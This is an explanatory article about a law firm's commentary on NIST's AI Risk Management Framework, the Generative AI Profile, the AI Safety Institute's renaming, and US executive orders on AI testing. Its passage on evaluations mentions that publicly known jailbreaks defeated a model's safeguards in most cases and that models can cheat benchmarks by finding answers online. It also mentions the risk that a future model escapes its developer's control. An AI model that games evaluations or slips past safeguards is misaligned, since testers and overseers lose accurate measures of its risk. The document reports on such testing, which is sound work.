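# Covington & Burling's commentary on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI standards

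## The law firm, its publications and the bodies that write AI standards

Covington & Burling is an American law firm that has published commentary on federal AI standards since 2022. Much of it deals with documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, standards and guidance. The main one is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023 for organizations that build or use AI. Although the framework is voluntary, companies pay lawyers to explain it, partly because a customer, a regulator or a court may later ask what precautions they took.

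### The firm and its AI practice

J. Harry Covington and Edward B. Burling opened Covington & Burling in Washington on January 1, 1919. By the firm's account, they foresaw an era of federal legislation, regulation and taxation, and wanted a firm in the capital that could advise corporations anywhere. The New Deal raised corporate demand for this expertise, according to the firm's *Firm History*. The firm now has more than 1,600 lawyers and advisors in 14 offices, including over 700 lawyers in Washington. It has advised companies for a century on what federal documents mean for them, and AI is a recent subject of that work.

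Covington's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 brochure, reports that the firm's AI practice has more than 275 clients and more than 300 members, but does not define who counts as either. The membership equals nearly a fifth of the firm and comes from 19 disciplines, including insurance coverage and white-collar defense, so many members presumably also do other work. The clients include companies that only buy AI, such as an airline contracting for generative AI services.

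Much of the work in the brochure is AI governance, meaning the internal rules and responsibilities by which an organization controls its use of AI. The firm drafts company policies and templates for vetting AI vendors, and it advises developers of general-purpose models on managing the risks of how customers use those models. It also litigates, and won the dismissal of a proposed class action over the use of public internet data in ChatGPT and other services. Its services include "engaging with" AI policy and legislation as well as tracking them, so Covington both explains AI policy to companies and helps them influence it.

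The brochure doesn't name most clients. Chambers, a directory that ranks law firms, names one, ByteDance/TikTok, for which Covington drafted a template agreement to license other companies' generative AI models. Chambers ranks the AI practice in Band 2, its second tier, nationwide.

A NIST release is relevant to several of these lines of work. A governance lawyer can build a client's policy around it, a procurement lawyer has to watch for it in government contracts, and a lobbyist wants to know the comment deadline. Writing about it also advertises the firm, and competitors write about NIST releases too. WilmerHale's *NIST Issues Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) came out four days after the framework and two days before Covington's post.

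### What it publishes and who writes it

Covington publishes its commentary on several blogs, chiefly Inside Global Tech, Inside Privacy, Inside Government Contracts and Global Policy Watch. The simplest posts cover a single release. Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022) appeared in April, while NIST was taking comments on its first draft. It lists eight questions on which NIST wanted feedback, the email address for comments and the April 29 deadline. Covington's *NIST Releases New Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) appeared six days after the final version. It describes the framework's two parts in order and gives almost no advice.

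The monthly series grew out of an earlier one on cybersecurity, in which Covington's government contracts lawyers tracked President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order. The thirtieth post in that earlier series, Covington's *October 2023 Developments Under President Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2023), also reported the president's new order on AI. A parallel series on the AI order began with a summary of the order's main provisions and related guidance from the White House budget office, then tracked its implementation monthly from November 2023. When the Trump Administration took office, much the same team continued under a new title, as in Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), *February 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration*. As of December 2026, the latest installment on the Inside Government Contracts topic page, Covington's *Artificial Intelligence*, is Lee, Huffman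 and colleagues (2025), *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration*. Later posts on the page cover single events.

The quarterly updates have continued for longer. Covington's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page on Inside Global Tech lists one for the third quarter of 2026, covering AI, connected and automated vehicles, and the Internet of Things. These updates cover Congress and the states as well as NIST.

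Longer papers have more room for advice. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Briefing Papers, a Thomson Reuters series for people who work on government contracts. It has 93 endnotes and ends with five practical guidelines. *Technology Industry Trends and M&A Outlook in the US* (Ponder, Lauber and colleagues, 2026) is for companies buying or selling technology businesses, and it treats regulation as a factor that can change what a business is worth.

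The commentary comes from lawyers in a range of practices. Jayne Ponder, an associate in Washington, co-wrote both of the firm's early posts on NIST. She advises companies on privacy and AI law, represents them in regulators' investigations and helps them make their case when regulators write rules. Her co-author in 2022 was Libbie Canter, a partner who designs governance programs for multinational companies and has helped clients prepare for state laws such as the Colorado AI Act. Ponder's co-authors in 2023 were Jennifer Johnson, who co-chairs the firm's technology and AI groups and often represents clients before the Federal Communications Commission, and Micaela McMurrough, another co-chair.

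Robert Huffman, who contributed to the monthly series and the Briefing Paper, advises government contractors and defends them in cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, recover money from those who defraud it. Matthew Shapanka, whose work is the closest to lawmaking, writes mostly about legislation. According to his biography, *Matthew Shapanka*, on Covington's Inside Global Tech, he represents clients before Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures, and has drafted dozens of bills and amendments. He was previously chief counsel to the Senate Rules Committee.

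### How to read law-firm commentary

Inside Global Tech has the label "Attorney Advertising" at the foot of its index page, Covington's *All Topics*. New York's rules of professional conduct, among others, require this label on lawyers' promotional material. It reflects why the firm publishes, not whether a given post is accurate. The Briefing Paper cautions that its guidelines do not replace professional representation in any specific situation. Both notices are common, but a company with a real compliance question should still consult a lawyer.

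The posts are a good guide to facts such as dates and document numbers. Readers can check these and the quotations against the original documents, and clients would complain if the firm misreported a comment deadline. But short summaries can mislead. In the Briefing Paper, Lee and colleagues describe the AI RMF as guidance for "private deployers of AI systems," meaning companies that use AI systems in their own decisions or services. Covington's own 2023 post quotes NIST as addressing organizations "designing, developing, deploying, or using" AI, which includes the companies that build it. A developer who read only the later paper could conclude that the framework was not meant for developers.

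The firm's interests are easier to see in what its lawyers select and recommend. Covington's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* for the third quarter of 2024 notes near the top that some of the developments give industry a chance to participate and comment. The Briefing Paper's first guideline is to watch for openings for private-sector input, and the paper presents the change in federal policy as an opportunity for industry to help shape regulation. Its second guideline is a warning that contractors who fail to meet new AI contract terms could face False Claims Act investigations, an area in which Huffman practices. The warning may well be right, but it is also good for the firm's business.

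Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 post on the AI RMF quotes a critic or discusses whether an organization that follows the framework ends up with safer AI. Both are summaries, and lawyers who appear before agencies on behalf of technology companies have little to gain from publicly evaluating an agency's work. These omissions are not evidence that the framework is either sound or weak. The posts are more useful as a record of what NIST published and what company lawyers thought worth passing on.

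### NIST, ISO and the difference between advice and law

NIST cannot fine a company for disregarding the AI RMF because Congress never made the framework binding. Morrison Foerster's *Risky Business*, another law firm's account of the 2023 release, traces the framework to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which required NIST to produce it. Using the framework is voluntary. NIST is a non-regulatory agency of scientists and engineers, with no power to police how companies use AI. A company that harms people with an AI system may still face a lawsuit or action by an agency with enforcement powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, under other laws.

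Four words recur in the commentary, and they carry different legal weight:

- **Guidance** is advice from a public body. The AI RMF is guidance, and an organization may adopt all of it, some of it or none.
- A **standard** is a set of practices or specifications that a recognized body has agreed on and published, usually by consensus among experts. Most standards are voluntary too, but many contain requirements definite enough for an outsider to check.
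- **Certification** is the result of such a check: an independent auditor's written finding that an organization or product meets a particular standard. It shows conformity on the date and within the scope of the audit, and it gives no immunity from the law.
- A **regulation** is a binding rule that an agency issues under authority from a statute. Breaking one can bring penalties.

Statutes and contracts often refer to voluntary standards, which can give those standards legal consequences. This is much of the reason lawyers keep track of standards.

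The best-known international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), non-governmental bodies in Geneva whose members represent countries' standards interests. ISO's American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit, not NIST. ISO and IEC publish information technology standards jointly, which is why the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization is called ISO/IEC 42001. ISO writes standards and sells copies, but outside auditors do the certification. NIST considered the international work from the start. One of the eight questions that Covington relayed in 2022 was whether the draft framework fit with standards from bodies such as ISO/IEC SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI.

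### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It set out a government-wide approach to promoting AI and managing its risks. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can require an agency to write a document, but it can impose duties on private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. A later president can revoke it.

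*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a client note from another law firm, Winston & Strawn, highlights one of the tasks the order gave NIST, which was to set standards for red-team testing before an AI system's public release. Red-team testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, so that its developer can find the flaws first. Section 4.5(a) also required the Secretary of Commerce to report on ways of labeling, authenticating and detecting synthetic content, meaning images, sound, video and text that AI has generated or altered, and this work went to NIST too.

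Covington's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) shows how long such an assignment can take. NIST asked for information in December 2023, published a draft in April 2024 and issued the final report on November 20, more than a year after the order. The report mainly covers attaching a record of origin to a file, through a watermark or digital signature, and using algorithms to tell synthetic material from real. NIST found "no silver bullet" in either approach. Other steps that followed the order, according to Covington, include the Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 companion to the AI RMF, and the US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST that tested advanced models.

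The same order directed the Commerce Department to set reporting requirements for developers of "dual-use foundation models," broadly the most powerful general-purpose systems, which could have military or other dangerous uses as well as civilian ones. The department proposed a rule in September 2024. A final rule would have bound those developers, which NIST's guidance could not do.

After the 2024 election, Covington reported that AI industry stakeholders expected the incoming administration to revoke the Biden order. Its lawyers thought a halt to the reporting rule was likely and said it was unclear whether more than 100 other completed agency actions would survive. President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to Lee and colleagues, called for further revocations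 of guidance issued under the Biden order.

The revocation did not affect the AI RMF's legal basis, because NIST had published the framework under the 2020 statute, nine months before that order. On February 14, 2025, less than four weeks after the revocation, NIST announced a new profile on AI and cybersecurity. Lee and colleagues reported that NIST named the AI RMF in its concept paper as one of two existing frameworks on which the new work could build.

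## What Covington told clients about the AI Risk Management Framework

### From the first draft to version 1.0

NIST wrote the AI RMF over 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organizations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), NIST promised a first draft for early 2022 and version 1.0 for early 2023, and it met both dates. When Ponder and Canter described the first draft in April 2022, companies could still influence the text. Ponder and Canter relayed NIST's questions, including whether the draft covered AI risks in enough detail for different uses, whether it would stay useful as the technology changed, and what was missing.

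According to Covington, the draft sorted the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system into three classes. Technical characteristics are those that designers and developers control directly and can generally measure with statistics. Socio-technical characteristics concern how people perceive AI systems, and measuring them takes human judgment. Guiding principles are broader social norms that should inform how organizations build and use AI.

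In the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics and described all seven as socio-technical. A developer reading the draft could have treated accuracy as purely statistical, but under version 1.0 people have to use judgment in choosing the metrics and thresholds for every characteristic, including accuracy. NIST also softened the draft's claim, which Covington had quoted, that "AI trustworthiness and risk are inversely related." In version 1.0, NIST wrote only that making a system more trustworthy "can reduce" negative risks.

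Covington's 2023 post gives the dates of the two earlier drafts but doesn't compare them with the final text, so a client who had planned around the three classes would not have learned from the post that NIST had dropped them.

### Risk, tolerance and when to stop

Covington's lawyers begin the summary in their February 2023 Inside Global Tech post with risk, and they accurately report NIST's definition of it as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. NIST gives no formula for combining the two. The lawyers add that AI risk can be hard to measure because, for example, a measurement early in a system's life may differ from a later one.

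NIST lists seven such difficulties. One that the lawyers left out matters to any company that buys AI instead of building it. The vendor may measure risk differently from the customer and may not disclose how. NIST also cautions that a risk isn't necessarily high or low just because a company can't measure it.

Covington's lawyers reported that NIST set no risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. They didn't give the reason, which is that acceptable risk depends on the use and the setting and changes over time. An error rate that is fine in software that suggests songs could be disastrous in software that reads X-rays. The lawyers also left out NIST's advice that organizations should follow their sector's existing rules or guidelines on tolerance, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves if there are none.

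Covington's most serious omission was NIST's guidance on when to stop. NIST wrote that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe ..." until the organization can manage the risk. Covington told readers only that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be "counterproductive," explaining that "not all failures can be addressed." NIST said that organizations can't *eliminate* all failures. Its wording is more demanding, because a company that can't eliminate a failure can still address it by catching it early or compensating the people it hurts.

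### The seven characteristics

Covington's post lists the seven characteristics by name without defining them. In brief, NIST means the following:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so under expected conditions |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
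| Secure and resilient | It resists attacks and unauthorized access, and withstands or recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information |
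| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organization looks for harmful bias and discrimination and reduces them |

Covington's lawyers correctly singled out "valid and reliable" as the necessary characteristic of trustworthy AI, since a system that gives wrong answers is no use however well it protects privacy. They reported that organizations can balance the other characteristics, but their summary makes this sound easier than it is. NIST wrote that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics," which limits how much of one a company can trade for another. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can also make a system less accurate, which can affect how fairly it treats people. NIST says companies should resolve such conflicts openly and be able to justify the result, but it doesn't say how to resolve them.

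### The four functions, with a worked example

The second part of the framework, the Core, contains four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result an organization should reach. Covington's lawyers described each function in a short paragraph that explains its purpose but not what a company would do in practice.

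In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys an AI tool that scores them and rejects the low scorers.

The company begins with Govern and writes an AI policy. The policy makes a senior executive responsible for the tool, adds the tool to an inventory of the company's AI systems and sets a risk tolerance of 150 points on the company's own scale. Covington's account of this function covers policies and accountability. It also mentions NIST's category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, which became a political target in 2025.

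Under Map, the company produces an impact assessment that records the tool's purpose, the people it affects and the components from the vendor. Those most at risk are the applicants, who never use the tool themselves. The two main risks the company identifies are that the tool may reject qualified people with career gaps, many of whom were ill or raising children, and that someone may steal the applicants' data. According to NIST, the company should know enough after this step to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Covington's summary leaves out that decision.

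For the Measure function, the company produces a test report. It runs the tool on 1,000 old applications from people its recruiters had judged to be qualified. The tool rejects 60 of the 200 with a career gap (30%), but only 8 of the other 800 (1%). The company notes in the report that its recruiters may have misjudged some of these people. NIST wants organizations to document what they can't measure and to involve assessors who were not the system's front-line developers, but Covington's post mentions neither point.

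The company then scores each risk by multiplying its probability by the number of people exposed and by a severity rating from 1 to 5. It expects 400 qualified applicants with career gaps each year.

| Risk | Probability | People exposed | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection, at first | 30% | 400 | 5 | 600 |
| Data theft, at first | 2% | 10,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Wrongful rejection, after human review | 5% | 400 | 5 | 100 |
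| Data theft, after faster deletion | 2% | 5,000 | 1 | 100 |

Under the Manage function, the company writes a treatment plan. Both risks exceed the tolerance of 150, and the company starts with the larger one. When the tool rejects an application with a career gap, a recruiter now reads it, and a second test finds wrongful rejections have fallen to 5%. The company also deletes applications after six months instead of a year, which halves the number of people whose data a thief could take. The plan records the remaining risk, names the person who can switch the tool off and gives rejected applicants a way to appeal.

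The result depends heavily on the severity scores, which the company chose. If it had rated wrongful rejection 1 instead of 5, the initial score would have been 120. The company could then have left the 30% error rate alone and still gone through all four functions. A score below 150 doesn't show whether the tool violates employment law. One of the Govern subcategories calls for organizations to manage their legal requirements too.

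Organizations may select from the Core's subcategories, which NIST does not present as a checklist or a fixed sequence. They can also adapt the functions to a particular setting in a document called a profile. Covington's lawyers described profiles as illustrative examples for a specific setting or application, and NIST gives a hiring profile as an example. The lawyers did not mention the use of profiles closest to a compliance project, in which a company describes how it manages AI risk now (a Current Profile) and how it wants to manage it (a Target Profile), then plans how to close the gap.

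### The Generative AI Profile

Some profiles are cross-sectoral, meaning they cover a technology or activity found in many industries. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) is a cross-sectoral profile for generative AI, written under Executive Order 14110. Like the framework, it is voluntary.

Covington's August 2024 post on Inside Global Tech covers the Generative AI Profile in two sentences, as part of a roundup of that summer's federal actions. The lawyers correctly wrote that the profile identifies 12 risks, and they introduced a partial list with the word "including." The table compares their list with NIST's full list.

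| Risk in the profile | What it covers | Named by Covington? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | Easier access to help with such weapons | No |
| Confabulation | False content that a system states confidently | No |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm | Partly, as "harmful" content |
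| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data | Yes |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing that models need | Yes |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, and outputs that are too alike | Bias only |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, or treating it as human | No |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | No |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on the models themselves | Yes |
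| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works | Yes |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual abuse images, among others | Yes |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data or software from third parties | No |

The lawyers left out five of the 12 risks. Several of those they named, such as privacy, bias and intellectual property, are already grounds for lawsuits against companies, so a law firm would naturally choose them. But the omission of confabulation is strange, because almost any company that gives customers a chatbot will run into it. CBRN information is a concern mainly for developers of the most capable models, and for them it could be the most serious risk in the profile.

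The profile also contains about 200 suggested actions, which the post doesn't mention. NIST attaches each action to a subcategory of the AI RMF and labels it with the risks it addresses, so a reader worried about confabulation can follow that label through the functions. Under Govern, NIST suggests setting minimum performance thresholds and checking them before approving a system's release. Under Measure, it suggests testing claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods. It also suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's outputs, both before release and during later monitoring. A company with an AI research assistant, for instance, could check a sample of the citations each month to see whether the documents exist and support the answers.

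### The instruction to revise the framework

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 100 policies. One was for NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change." Covington reported this recommendation at least twice. Its monthly series mentioned it in one clause, in a list of other recommendations. A fuller post on Inside Energy and Environment, another of the firm's blogs, covered it under the heading "'Woke AI' Revisions" and contrasted it with a withdrawn Biden-era document that had emphasized protections against algorithmic discrimination.

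Both posts quote the instruction accurately, but in the fuller one the lawyers also wrote that the plan "eliminates DEI considerations from federal AI frameworks." That overstates the plan, which only recommended a revision that NIST still had to write.

Neither post identifies the passages at stake. Version 1.0 has a Govern category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and NIST recommends diverse teams in several other places. One Measure subcategory covers environmental impact. But the two main parts of the framework never mention misinformation or climate change by name. The Generative AI Profile covers misinformation under information integrity. A literal revision of the framework could therefore be short, unless NIST also rewrites the profile or applies the instruction to passages on fairness and bias.

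More than a year later, the revision was still unfinished. In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the online copy of the framework's opening pages, carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on September 30, 2026, still links to the framework. (The page's title follows an executive order issued the day before. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" but left legal definitions unchanged for now.) In November, Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) still matched company controls to the original 72 subcategories. NIST appears not to have released a new version by December 2026, so companies were still working from the 2023 text.

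NIST has started on new profiles. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) explain that operators will increasingly rely on AI in their information technology and industrial control systems. ANSI (2026), the American member of ISO, describes possible uses, including simulations that help staff manage data centers in an emergency. Outsiders can join a group that will comment on drafts. By the time the accounting firm KPMG published its alert *Cybersecurity* (2026), the AI and cybersecurity profile that NIST announced in February 2025 had reached a preliminary draft. That profile extends NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI RMF.

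### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

A skeptic could argue that the AI RMF changes little. It is voluntary, and a company that uses it can set its own tolerance, choose its own subcategories and assess its own work. The company in the job-screening example could have excused a 30% error rate by changing one number. NIST partly agrees, writing in 2023 that using the framework alone will not create the accountability, culture or incentives that risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior leaders.

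There is also no good measure of how well the framework works. Covington's lawyers told clients in 2023 that NIST would evaluate the framework's effectiveness. In July 2026, NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) page still described these evaluations as future work.

The argument for the framework is that it is flexible. Baker McKenzie's *United States*, a note from another law firm, points out that NIST kept the text general because it wrote for organizations in almost any sector, with almost any use of AI. A fixed limit on errors that suited a hospital would make no sense for a music service, and a small firm may only have enough staff to adopt a few of the subcategories.

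Baker McKenzie's lawyers also suggest a stricter way to use the framework. A company would go through every action in the Playbook, NIST's online collection of suggestions for carrying out the framework, and record whether each is relevant and why. It would then list what it does about the relevant ones, fix the gaps and repeat the exercise regularly. The lawyers warn companies to avoid waiving attorney-client privilege when they seek legal advice during this process. This advice is more practical than Covington's 2023 post, and following it would make a company's choices much easier for an outsider to question.

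Many kinds of organizations can use the AI RMF because it is flexible, but its flexibility is not evidence that using it makes their AI systems safer. NIST could provide some of that evidence through its planned evaluations. It expects to hold a formal review of the framework, with outside input, no later than 2028.

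## From the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The AI RMF leaves testing to the organization that uses the framework. The government set out to test the most advanced models itself through the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Biden Administration announced AISI, housed within NIST, on November 1, 2023, two days after the president signed Executive Order 14110. AISI's strategic vision of May 2024 set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices and supporting other institutions that work on safety. In practice, AISI wrote guidance for developers and tested their models, and participation was voluntary.

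### What Covington reported in 2024

On July 26, 2024, AISI released draft guidelines called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Inside Global Tech covered them in three sentences, in the same roundup as the Generative AI Profile. Covington's lawyers wrote that the draft outlined ways to prevent malicious actors from recreating these models or using them to harm the public, and included recommendations on red-team testing. They added that AISI would take comments until September 9.

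They didn't explain what a developer would have to do. The draft's seven objectives for developers include anticipating how people might misuse a planned model, protecting the model from theft, measuring and managing the risk before release, and watching for misuse afterward. The draft deals only with deliberate misuse, so a developer worried about a model that malfunctions would need other guidance.

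On August 29, AISI announced agreements with two companies. Covington reported that each company would let AISI examine its major new models before and after release, for research on evaluating the models' capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. Covington did not name the companies, but NIST had identified them in its announcement as OpenAI and Anthropic. Other large developers, including Google and Meta, had not signed such agreements.

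Covington's lawyers wrote that the agreements built on voluntary commitments the White House had received from "16 U.S. AI companies" since 2023. (Two of the 16, Cohere and Stability AI, were not American.) The comparison is useful to a client because no law required either the agreements or the commitments.

### A new name and a new list of tasks

AISI's position weakened after President Trump took office, and it did not take part in the Paris AI summit of February 2025. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities, according to an early draft of a press release. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

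The headline of Lutnick's statement on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science." A week earlier, Lutnick had talked about the need for a place to check whether a model is safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it," according to *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article on the entertainment technology site ETCentric.

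According to NIST (2025), CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. The announcement included a list of tasks, which SSTI, an organization that follows innovation policy, also published. The center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists nearly the same tasks, with "AI" replaced by "SI," for "super intelligence." The center's current name, its third, came into use after the September 2026 order on that term.

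| Area of work | AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Voluntary safety practices, such as the misuse guidelines | Voluntary guidelines and standards, mainly on security |
| Agreements with developers | Access to new models before and after release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations |
| Main risks | AI safety in general, with early work on misuse | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
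| Foreign models | Not among its three goals | Testing adversaries' systems for capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence |
| International work | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign rules and seeking US dominance of AI standards |

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, gave the group's view that this was a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." The group credited this continuation to support from both parties, industry and the public. Paulo Carvao, a Harvard fellow who writes about technology policy, instead saw a real change in priorities.

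For a developer with an agreement, the continuity reading is more accurate. The same body inside NIST would still ask for the developer's models and test whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it would still have no power to punish the developer.

Carvao is right about the purpose of the work, though. A tester can show today that a model finds software flaws or gives useful advice about a toxin. It's much harder to show in advance that a future model will escape its developer's control, and that risk isn't on the task list. CAISI was also given the job of representing American companies' interests against foreign regulators. That job fits poorly with testing American models for dangers, because the regulators may be worried about the same dangers.

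### CAISI's part in the AI Action Plan

The White House gave CAISI more tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The 28-page plan followed more than 10,000 public comments. According to Covington, its recommendations fall under three pillars: faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. President Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on data center permits, "woke AI" in government procurement, and AI exports.

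Covington's monthly post on these events concentrates on procurement, its authors' field. It explains, for instance, that agencies would have to put new terms into contracts for large language models. A vendor whose model failed the government's tests of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality could have to pay for decommissioning it. The post never mentions CAISI, though it links to a longer Covington post on the plan. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, would have had to look elsewhere for the recommendations that concerned them most.

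The plan's main tasks for CAISI were these:

- Evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.
- Assess adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence, and test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.
- Help other federal agencies learn to evaluate AI for their own purposes.
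- Work with the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, on making AI systems easier to understand, control and defend against attack.
- Help NIST bring AI into the standards and practices that organizations use to respond to incidents.

CAISI has followed up on several of these. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. According to NIST's news page, CAISI also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through a shared platform called USAi.

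The work on incidents began with a workshop on May 14, 2026, in which more than 400 people took part. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the plan's instruction there as their starting point, in *AI Incident Management*. NIST published a report on the findings that November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" among the incidents the report covers. This scope is broader than that of the 2024 misuse guidelines, and AISI would have called some of it safety.

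Covington's second-quarter update described the agreements that CAISI announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. None of the three companies was part of the August 2024 announcement. Also in May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium of outside organizations that AISI had set up to help with its research. The consortium now focuses on AI innovation and adoption and has six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

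### How an evaluation works

CAISI has no authority to order a company to hand over an unreleased model, so an evaluation of one begins with an agreement. The company gives the testers access before release, after release or both. CAISI leads the unclassified testing and can bring in the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, which know more about particular weapons and threats.

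One common method is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of problems that software gives to the model and then grades. It's inexpensive and easy to repeat, but testers can run the same benchmark in different ways and get different scores. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to such testing and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge." A model can also cheat, for example by finding an answer online instead of working it out, a problem CAISI has written about on its research blog.

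Another method measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Testers might ask two groups of novices to plan the same laboratory procedure and let only one group use the model. This comes closer to showing whether the model would help a real attacker, but it takes more time and many more people. CAISI also has a draft guide to uplift studies and is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027.

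AISI's fall 2024 test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows what the public can learn from this work. Before the model's release, AISI and the British institute tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. In their joint report that November, about a month after the release, AISI wrote that publicly known tricks had defeated the safeguards it tested in most cases.

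AISI had no power to delay that release, and CAISI has no such power today. CAISI also cannot require a company to provide a model, allow more time for testing or fix the problems testers find. Companies can avoid the testing by declining to sign an agreement.

CAISI does not need permission, however, to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has assessed two from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI can therefore test some of the Chinese models it has orders to examine more freely than the unreleased American models that may be the most capable.

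### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing before release. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains the text, does not name CAISI. The order gave three departments 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST.

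The system has two parts. The first is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and for setting a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The second is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners," and work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

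The order therefore doesn't guarantee CAISI a role, and the NSA makes the most important decision. But the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was ordinary at hacking and unusually helpful with a pathogen would not qualify. CAISI's own agreements would still be the more natural way to test such a model.

Outsiders can't tell how the two routes fit together. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalized the voluntary framework on August 3 without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, a lawyer can tell a client that participation is voluntary but not what the client would be agreeing to.

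The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry could find software vulnerabilities and coordinate fixes. Covington reported the launch of one, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, and described it as the latest in a series of administration actions. The clearinghouse is more immediately useful than the testing framework to most of the firm's clients, since they all run software and few build frontier models.

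### Leadership, secrecy and money

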